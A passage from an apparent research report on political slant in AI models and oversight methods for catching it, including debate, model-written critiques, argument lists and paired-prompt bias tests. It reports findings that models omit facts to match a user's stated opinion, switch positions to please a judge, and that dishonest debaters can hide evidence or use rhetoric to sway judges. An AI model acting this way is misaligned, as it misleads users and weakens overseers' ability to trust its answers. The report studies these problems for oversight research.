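A lean is entrenched if it persists or grows from one generation of models to the next and becomes hard to remove. Removing it isn't technically difficult at present. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the left or the right by fine-tuning it on 30,000 to 35,000 short texts. The bigger risk is that nobody sees a reason to remove the lean, because the models, the judges and the users have all shifted together. Four developments could contribute to this, though observations support only parts of them.

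| Development | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reuse reward models for new chatbots | No direct evidence on political lean | The lean grows with each round of training |
| AI judges replace raters | AI judges supply many preferences, and may vary less than people | Political dissent disappears from the data |
| Models learn from other models' answers | A new model adopts the positions in those answers | The lean builds up over several generations |
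| People influenced by AI give later feedback | AI shifts people's judgements and political views | Their shifted views change the next model |

The effect of reusing a reward model is easy to calculate. If each chatbot starts from the previous one and trains on the same reward, the earlier formula for training's best solution gives, after $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\eta\, r(x,y)}.$$

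Ten light rounds then have the same effect as one round with ten times the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, where slanted answers won 55% of mixed pairs, one round at an inverse temperature of 1 would raise their share only from 20% to 23%. Ten such rounds would raise it to 65%, though no single round would look alarming.

Pretraining a new model would break this chain. It is unclear how often the large developers reuse a reward model without pretraining a new model. Collecting new choices from raters would help, but might not be enough. If the developer builds the new reward model from an old chatbot, Christian and colleagues' results suggest that some of the old values could survive.

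AI judges already supply many of the preferences that researchers train on. Bhatia and colleagues note that in widely used datasets, models often write the answers and an existing reward model scores them. These judges have biases, and they may also remove disagreement. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base models with their fully trained versions as stand-ins for human annotators. The trained versions had more systematic bias but far less random variation, although the paper calls this soft evidence. A pool of people usually includes some who dislike the majority's slant, and their choices partly offset it. An AI judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time doesn't provide this correction, even if a developer consults it many times.

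The clearest evidence that one model's politics can pass to another comes from supervised training. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers, and Bhatia and colleagues' models became more neutral after training on it. Those models picked up caution, but a lean could spread in the same way. Rozado suggested that so many chatbots might lean left because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, though he thought it would be surprising if this explained every case. In both examples, models learn from another model only once, so they don't show that a lean grows as models learn from one another repeatedly.

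### When AI changes the people who judge it

AI could also change the views of people who later give feedback on it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, recreated most of this feedback loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

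Another 50 people then did the task with this model. They judged each group of faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their first answer for each group was "more sad" 50% of the time at the start, an average of 56% while they worked with the model, and 61% by the end. In a version where people learned from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

The image model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a bias of three percentage points added, it reproduced those three points. Trained on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group of faces as sad. It had to give one answer for each group, so a slight imbalance could decide every case. Raters' choices are noisy too, but a reward model fitted to a 53% preference learns only a small gap in reward, about 0.12. Exaggeration would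 have to come from a later step, such as heavy optimisation.

People also misjudged how much the AI had influenced them. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm improved their own estimates, so repeated contact with an AI can correct people's errors as well as add to them.

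Most of these tasks were perceptual and had right answers, and none was political. The closest to a social question used AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. After seeing them, people picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The earlier experiments with slanted chatbots and writing assistants partly fill this gap by showing that AI can shift political views. But Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second model on people's shifted judgements, so they didn't test the full feedback loop. They also didn't test how long the shift lasted.

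A complete loop would increase a political lean only if the model leaned further than its raters. In the earlier example, the rater pool was three-quarters Democratic and its average position was −0.5 on the scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model trained to look neutral to those raters would settle at −0.2. If people gradually move toward the answers they read, these raters would move toward the centre, and the next model would lean less.

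The loop runs the other way if optimisation pushes the model further left than its raters, for example to −0.8. Reading its answers would then draw the raters further left, and their feedback in the next round would reflect that shift. This is closer to what happened with the faces, where the model was more biased than the people it had learned from. A developer could find out which case applies by measuring its model and its raters on the same scale, using judges who hadn't spent months reading the model's answers.

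## Does debate help judges see through a one-sided case?

Raters can't mark an answer down for leaving out a fact they have never heard of. Debate is meant to solve this by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Winning depends partly on bringing up whatever the other side has left out.

Experiments suggest that debate helps judges on factual questions, mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. There is less evidence about judges who already hold opinions, and very little about political questions that have no correct answer.

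### How an opponent exposes an omission

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, the developer could drop the debate and use only the model's opening answer, because the model would have learned to avoid answers that an opponent could refute.

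The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. From this exchange, a judge who had never thought about passports learns about the problem and a solution.

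Slanted answers often contain no lies, so for debate to help with them, it must also be harder to win with a selective case than to expose what the case leaves out. This seems plausible for the rent cap. Suppose one debater argues for keeping the cap because rents rose by 6% in the capped flats and 19% elsewhere. The other replies that applications to build rental flats fell by 30% and that owners sold 4% of the capped flats. The first responds that interest rates rose in the same years. After these three short turns, the judge has seen nearly every fact in the balanced answer, without needing to know beforehand that landlords sometimes sell capped flats.

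An opponent also makes it harder for a debater to raise an objection only to dismiss it. The third answer about rents mentioned the fall in building, then attributed it to rising interest rates rather than the cap. In a debate, the other side could reply that higher rates might explain only part of the fall.

Debate would leave some omissions uncorrected, because neither debater gains from raising a fact that helps neither side. For example, three years may be too short to judge a rent cap, but a debater who says so weakens its own case too. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can answer the question with confidence, which would help bring out facts like this one. But a third option, such as paying tenants a housing allowance, may never come up if the only two positions are keeping the cap and scrapping it.

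Slant in emphasis is harder to expose. A debate usually follows one disputed point at a time, while a judgement about rent control has to weigh several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this would work in general. A summary with four sentences on tenants and half a sentence on construction might contain no false claim, though an opponent could still object to the proportions.

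*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes another weakness. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the opponent can't locate the false step and show it to the judge. This may be less of a problem with omissions, because an opponent can name a missing sales figure in one sentence.

### Judges who could not see the evidence

To test whether the opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. The consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the point that a person deciding whether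 to accept one model's answer is effectively in a consultancy. The same is true of a rater who scores a single slanted answer, except that the rater may not be able to ask questions.

Michael and colleagues had people, most of them from a university debating team, argue over questions about science fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, only the arguments and short verified quotations. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer (p = 0.04).

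The judges' mistakes are especially relevant to slant because 52% of the consultancies they got wrong involved a dishonest consultant keeping key evidence from them, though that figure comes from only about 25 mistakes. Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates (5.8% against 3.5%), so the problem was which passages they saw. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy (78% against 80%).

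AI debaters did better in a later experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judges were paid annotators, trained and screened for the study, so they were closer to professional raters than most of the participants described so far. On questions about similar stories, the judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

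Khan and colleagues also used methods such as best-of-N to make the AI speakers more persuasive, this time with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultants argue unopposed, and the added persuasiveness helped their wrong answers more than their right ones. These results are relevant to preference training, which also selects for what judges like.

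Both experiments relied on quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Political debaters would need something similar, such as figures from a source that both sides accept. The 30% fall in building applications would be easy to check this way. Sources are more likely to differ on how much of the fall the cap caused.

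Debate helps less when judges and debaters have the same information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. This suggests that debate would help more with slant by omission, where the rater is missing a fact, than with slant in wording or emphasis, where nothing is hidden from the rater.

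Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot with its own slant would behave. When it argued without an opponent, the judge was as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges who already had a view

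*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people often have strong beliefs. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream scientific beliefs about the pandemic, and half held sceptical ones. They assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Scientific papers provided the correct answers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, citing sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

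| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the paper's summary presents these figures as gains in accuracy. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point lead could be due to chance (p = 0.2). A regression that allowed for repeated judgements by the same people didn't clearly show that debate helped one group more than the other (p = 0.13).

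When a consultant made a one-sided case for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right answer gave it up about half the time, and judges who already held the wrong one kept it 81% of the time. Debate gave mainstream judges some protection. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of all their debates, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancies.

It is less clear that debate overcame anyone's prejudices. Sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream ones before the sessions began, perhaps because many claims were too specific to judge from general beliefs about the pandemic. A harder test would use claims that one group reliably gets wrong.

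Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to that. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which pointed toward the wrong answers on more specific questions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

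So debate can correct mistaken beliefs, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The 507 people were split among five conditions, with about 100 in each, so the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. People may also give up a belief about supersonic aircraft more readily than one that matters to their politics.

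Combining several people's verdicts helped. When groups voted after reading a debate, with confident judges' votes counting more, they were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate before voting didn't improve accuracy. Voting works well here because most individuals were right after the debate, which wouldn't be the case for a slant that most raters miss.

AI judges had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. Without a persona, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. With a persona, its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. It is unclear why a persona would help, and after debates GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of the people it was imitating only 66% of the time.

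In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who wanted to replace human judges with an AI model would need to test that model first.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

People can hear both sides and still be swayed by how one of them argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used manipulative rhetoric, sometimes against the real culprit and sometimes against an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same evidence. The rhetoric shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

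Training debaters on verdicts like these would reward the rhetoric. A shift of 8.6 points from an even split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. In the earlier worked example, a gap of 0.20 more than tripled the share of slanted answers under strong optimisation.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the researchers screened the debates with six AI models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the manipulative side and none away from it. Unscreened debates would probably have had a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric, so the screened debates may be a reasonable guide to what heavy training would produce.

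Real opponents might also do better than the ones in this experiment, whose speeches didn't respond to the manipulation. The result is clear only for the four rhetorical techniques combined. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Of the people who read a manipulated debate, 30% correctly identified the manipulative side and 11% identified the type of rhetoric. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that noticing manipulation protects people from it. But the researchers asked about bias only after people had given their verdicts, and the same pattern would appear if people are quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

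Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. People chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They also chose the manipulative side more often when it spoke first (67% against 50%). But the experiment used only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of a story. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Still, about six in ten people sided with the first speaker in both pairs, as an order effect would predict.

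In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge had the opposite preference, favouring the second speaker in five of six pairings of AI debaters. In that format, the second speaker could answer the first in every round and always had the last word.

Developers can correct for speaking order more easily than for rhetoric. Irving and colleagues suggested letting both debaters write at the same time, or holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. Reversing the order cancels the order bias on average, but it doubles the work and doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

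Rhetoric might have less influence if judges concentrated on the evidence. In the detective experiment, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other explanations were right 46% of the time. But better judges may pay more attention to physical evidence anyway. To see whether focusing on it helps, researchers would need to instruct a random half of the judges to do so.

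### Questions with no correct answer

Most debate experiments score judges against a known answer, but the question of whether the council should keep the rent cap has no such answer. A judge can learn from a debate that building applications fell by 30%, but how much this matters compared with tenants' security depends on the judge's values. If most judges are tenants and the debater defending the cap wins, the verdict may reflect the judges' values more than the arguments. Training on these verdicts could teach a model to favour the cap, and the debates would make the process look fairer than it was.

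Carro and colleagues' 2025 study comes closest to testing debate on such questions, though only with an AI judge. It used 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four AI models for their own views, several times each, and had them debate both for and against those views. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing the debater's view, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant.

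The researchers think the first result supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' own views. It chose the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suspect that its own views substantially influenced its choices. If AI models tend to share views, arguments for a debater's own view would win more often even if they were no better. This would also explain how the less persuasive arguments could get higher ratings for quality.

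Both explanations raise concerns about slant. A developer would probably use copies of one model as the two debaters. If that model leans left, it might argue the right-leaning case less well, or an AI judge might already disagree with that case. Using human judges with varied politics would help with bias in judging but would not strengthen the weaker argument.

Letting debaters choose their own side would carry a further risk, which assigning sides avoids. Irving and colleagues' original proposal lets debaters choose, and even lets both defend the same answer. In the 2025 study, models often abandoned their own view when the researchers described a judge who was likely to oppose it. If both debaters switched to the judge's side, the judge would hear no opposing case, just as with a sycophantic chatbot.

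For value questions, debate may be more useful if the judge doesn't have to decide which policy is right. Two AI systems could debate whether the slanted rent answer leaves out anything important. One would point to the missing building figures, and the other could reply that interest rates explain them. The rater would then score the answer. Tenants and landlords should be able to agree on whether it mentions the 30% fall. They may still disagree about whether it needed to, but that is a narrower question than whether to keep the cap.

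In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly used debate to help a judge assign rewards to proposed answers. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 review of this research, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To help a rater judge an answer about a local rent cap, the debaters would probably need access to building figures that the rater didn't know.

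*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems cooperate instead of competing, by reducing a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. In the rent cap example, they might separate the factual question of how much the cap reduced building from the question of how much weight future tenants deserve. The judge could then assess the evidence on the first question without treating it as an answer to the second. But cooperation removes the reward for exposing what the other side left out, and two copies of the same model could easily leave out the same thing.

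Debate also takes time. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 11 minutes, longer than any of the rating tasks described earlier. Training a model to predict the judges' verdicts would reduce the time judges spend, but the model could also learn to favor rhetoric as they do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using oversight methods of this kind in production.

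## Can counterarguments, critiques or paired questions expose slant?

A full debate takes time to produce and read. A developer could instead give raters something shorter, such as a critique of the answer or a list of the arguments it leaves out. Comparing a model's answers to opposite requests can also reveal uneven treatment that raters might not notice in either answer alone.

### Critiques written by a model

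*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model's critiques help people find flaws. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a long passage and listed as many problems with it as they could. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The researchers had people write some of the summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw.

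Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, so they still missed more than half. Most of the critiques pointed out omissions from a summary, and raters' complaints about omissions increased more than any other kind. This is encouraging because omissions are the form of slant that raters find hardest to notice.

Omissions are also easier to find in a summary than in an answer about a rent cap. The model and the raters both had the passage, so they could check the summary against it, but no single text contains everything relevant to a rent cap. A model with the city's housing statistics could point out that the answer left out the 30% fall in building applications, but a model with only general knowledge could do little more than warn that caps sometimes discourage building.

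It is unclear from the experiment how the model's critiques affect false alarms. The model had to write critiques even for perfect summaries, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of raters' criticisms valid when raters had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so raters weren't accepting everything they saw. But raters with help made more criticisms, and the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

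False alarms could cancel the benefit of critiques for training. In the earlier worked example, a flag lowers an answer's win rate by 25 points, whether or not the flag is correct. Suppose raters wrongly flag 5% of balanced answers. At an inverse temperature of 10, the slanted share would fall from 20% to 17% if raters caught 27% of slanted answers without critiques, and to 3% if they caught 45% with critiques. If critiques also raised the false-alarm rate by 18 points, to 23%, the share would stay at 17%.

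In preference training, raters also usually compare two answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried helping people with comparisons but found that task harder to work with, so their results come from people criticising one summary at a time.

The critiques could themselves be slanted. If a model writes three objections to every answer against the rent cap and one to every answer in favour, raters will mark down the answers against it more often and believe they are being thorough. A developer could check for this by having the model critique equally good cases for opposite sides and comparing the critiques.

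### A list of missing arguments

A fluent answer can draw a critic's attention to the points it already discusses. A list of arguments avoids this if the person or model writing it sees only the question. The rater then checks which arguments the answer includes. Here is how the three answers about rents would do:

| Consideration | Balanced answer | Slanted answer | Answer that says the cap is not to blame |
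|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rose less in capped flats | Included | Included | Included |
| Fewer tenants moved out | Included | Included | Included |
| Building applications fell by 30% | Included | Hinted at, without the figure | Included, then dismissed |
| Owners sold 4% of capped flats | Included | Missing | Missing |
| Interest rates also rose | Included | Missing | Included |

The list helps raters notice the missing sales figure. But a simple count would give the third answer four points out of five and make it look nearly balanced, so raters would need to separately record any points that an answer dismisses unfairly. The list also doesn't help them notice loaded words like "punishing" or an order that buries one side's evidence.

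If raters counted every omission, they would penalise balanced answers too, because no short answer can cover ten considerations. The model could then learn to write longer answers. Raters would do better to compare how much of each side's case the answer includes.

There is some reason to expect this to work, since Gehlbach and colleagues and Brenner and colleagues reduced one-sided judgements by drawing people's attention to the missing side. Neither team asked people to score an answer with a list beside it, so the effect on ratings of slanted answers is uncertain.

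Human-written lists of arguments already exist for some national issues. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, collected arguments on 107 contested American issues from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They gave these arguments to nine AI models and measured which side the models favoured. Without the arguments, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 39% of model-issue pairs. Adding arguments shifted every model's position on many issues.

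An AI grader might therefore benefit from a list even more than a person would, since it could otherwise start with a firm view. But a one-sided list could push its verdict toward that side, or away from it. One-sided arguments against a TikTok ban made one small model 12.2% more supportive of the ban.

ProCon doesn't cover a particular city's rent cap. A developer could have a model write the list, but if that model is similar to the one that wrote the answer, it might leave out the same things. Local officials, tenants' groups and landlords' groups would be more likely to mention the sales figure, though paying them to write lists for thousands of questions would be expensive.

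### Ratings after the consequences are known

In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, raters judged the assistant after seeing a simulated outcome. This works because the assistant's claims don't affect the simulation. Exaggeration can make a customer expect a better vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't change the features of the simulated one, such as whether it has a filter.

The method also made people's first impressions more informative. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction right after the conversation did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done (p = 0.47), but when it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, the correlation was significant (p = 0.0005).

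The outcome of a rent cap would have to be forecast, and the forecaster could be slanted. Random errors wouldn't encourage the chatbot to mislead. But if the forecaster consistently underestimated how much caps reduce construction, raters would conclude that caps turn out well and would prefer answers supporting them.

Hindsight also reveals only the outcome of the choice someone made. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the assistant had discouraged them from buying a suitable product. Similarly, a city that scraps its cap can't observe what would have happened if the cap had stayed.

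A more practical version for political answers would show raters the missing evidence instead of predicting consequences. Raters would score the slanted rent answer, learn about the sales and the fall in building that it left out, and then score it again. A large drop would suggest that the first score depended on what they didn't know. The developer could then train on the second score. The method would catch selection bias only if someone had found the missing evidence.

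Little evidence suggests that training on hindsight in one area would fix slant in others. After training only on shopping, Liang and colleagues' model improved from 0.44 to 0.50 on a benchmark for invented facts. Its score on the benchmark's measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Asking for both sides

Paired prompts are two requests that differ only in the side they favour. Suppose one person asks a chatbot for the best case for keeping the rent cap, and another asks for the best case for scrapping it. The first gets this answer:

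> Keep the cap. Rents rose by just 6% in the capped flats, compared with 19% elsewhere, and fewer tenants had to leave their homes.

The second gets this:

> Some people argue that the cap may discourage building. Others point out that it has helped tenants. The issue is complex, and the council will need to weigh it carefully.

The second answer looks merely cautious on its own, but is clearly less helpful when compared with the first, because it hedges, gives no figures and brings in the opposing view. A grader can notice this without knowing about the fall in building applications, so paired prompts work well for catching uneven effort, hedging and tone.

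Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The test's main score, even-handedness, depended on whether the two answers in a pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness | Standing instructions during the test |
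|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its usual ones |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its usual ones |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its usual ones |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its usual ones |

The standing instructions complicate the ranking. Claude's instructions told it to be balanced on political questions, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions it has in ChatGPT. All six models are also from 2025. Anthropic still includes a section on political bias and even-handedness in its June 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

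The test also recorded refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of answers, compared with 31% for Llama 4. But the grader looked partly for words like "however" and "although", which a model can add without giving the other side's best argument. And someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to acknowledge opposing views.

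A model that scores well on paired prompts may still give a slanted answer to a neutral question. It could write equally strong essays for and against the cap on request, but favour the cap when someone asks what the council should do. Many people ask neutral questions like this, so a developer would need to test them separately.

Equally strong answers can also be wrong when the evidence is uneven. In some of Anthropic's prompts, the user asks what research supports a position. If ten good studies support one side and two support the other, an honest model will give a stronger answer to the user who asks about the first side. A grader that expects similarly strong evidence for both sides could mark this as bias, and a model could raise its score by exaggerating the weaker case.

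Anthropic's checks on the grader are reassuring, but chance could explain much of the agreement they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a sample, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. But the six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

The graders' disagreements matter more for subtle slant. The Anthropic appendix reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer merely said the issue was complex, much like the second answer about scrapping the cap. Claude failed such pairs. A developer's choice of grader could therefore determine whether the test catches this kind of evasion.

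### Scoring answers one at a time

In OpenAI's political-bias test, an AI grader scores each answer separately. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader checks for five faults, including one-sided coverage, which OpenAI calls "asymmetric coverage".

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The three most common faults were uneven coverage, stating political opinions as the model's own, and amplifying the user's emotive language. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

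OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 1,000 dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The estimate also leaves out any slant the grader failed to notice.

A commentary from the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, objects that slanting a question changes what it asks. For example, one of OpenAI's questions asks why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, while another asks about the biggest costs of an open border, so good answers to the two should differ. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by scoring each answer on its own, but differences between the scores for liberal and conservative questions are still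 harder to interpret.

Another objection in the commentary is that nobody needs to hear both sides of flat-earth theory. OpenAI's rule exempts such extreme cases, but the grader still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

For omissions, a bigger weakness is that the grader needs the missing information to detect them. A grader without information about the 30% fall in building applications can't detect that the slanted rent answer omits the fall.

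Fu and colleagues dealt with this by giving their AI judges the facts. Each of their 450 political questions came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, new renewable energy investment rose 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose 12% after air quality rules were tightened. Thirteen models commented on the items, and a panel of three AI judges marked each answer for the four forms of slant.

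| What the user had disclosed | Answers with structural bias | Answers with selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political identity | 30% | 20% |
| A political opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Models left out one side's facts about three times as often when a user stated an opinion. The slant usually followed the user's view, so the effect is sycophantic. It is large enough to be worth testing for in any chatbot, and it suggests that developers can't rely on neutral questions alone to find selection bias.

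The results for framing and normative bias are less useful because, for most models and topics, the judges found each in more than half of the answers even when the user had disclosed nothing. The researchers had instructed the models to give an opinion, which probably explains many of the moral judgements.

Framing bias sometimes became less common as other kinds of slant increased. When Google's Gemma 4 was given a user's political identity, the share of its answers on the economy with structural bias rose from 16% to 63%, but the share with framing bias fell from 82% to 47%. Uneven hedging may add little to an answer that is already openly one-sided. A developer who tracked only framing bias would have concluded that the answers had improved.

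The AI judges also need more checking against people. Three volunteers rated the political stance of 100 answers, and their average ratings correlated moderately with the judges' scores (0.63). This check didn't cover the four forms of slant. Two of the three judges were also among the models being tested.

One published example suggests that the judges may exaggerate slant. A model's answer about the air quality rules expressed concern for small businesses but suggested considering both the environment and the local economy. The judges gave it an average of 8.5 on a scale where 10 is extremely right-leaning.

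### AI graders with biases of their own

An AI grader's verdict can depend on who it is told wrote the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 AI-written statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source given and nine times with different claims about who or what had written it, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

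Without a source, the models' average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell for all four models when the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China". It fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points out of 100 overall and 24 on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

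Developers can avoid much of this bias by hiding the source from the grader. The high agreement between models may be harder to deal with. The other three models usually agreed with statements that one model wrote, so adding more AI judges may not add much political variety. People tend to see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased, and AI graders could have the same weakness, although Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than judgements of slant.

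AI graders can also place the centre differently from people. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label news articles that people had already classified as left, centre or right. In both collections, it mistook left-leaning articles for centrist ones more often than it did right-leaning articles. In one collection, it labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles as centrist.

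Lin and colleagues attribute this to a left lean in the model. The articles could be part of the reason, because the left-leaning ones were longer on average and tended to show their slant later. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current graders, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating today's errors.

GPT-3.5 classed about 70% of its own continuations of news articles as centrist, while methods based on comparisons with human-written articles put the figure at around 15%. When GPT-3.5 had left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event for reference, its labels followed a similar pattern to those from one of these methods. An AI grader may therefore judge slant better when it has outside material to compare an answer with.

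### When both answers leave out the same thing

Outside material is especially important for paired prompts, because a model can treat both sides alike and still leave out the strongest evidence for one of them. Suppose another chatbot gives this case for keeping the rent cap:

> The cap should stay. Rents rose by 6% in the capped flats and by 19% elsewhere, so it has saved tenants money. It also gives them more security.

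And this case for scrapping it:

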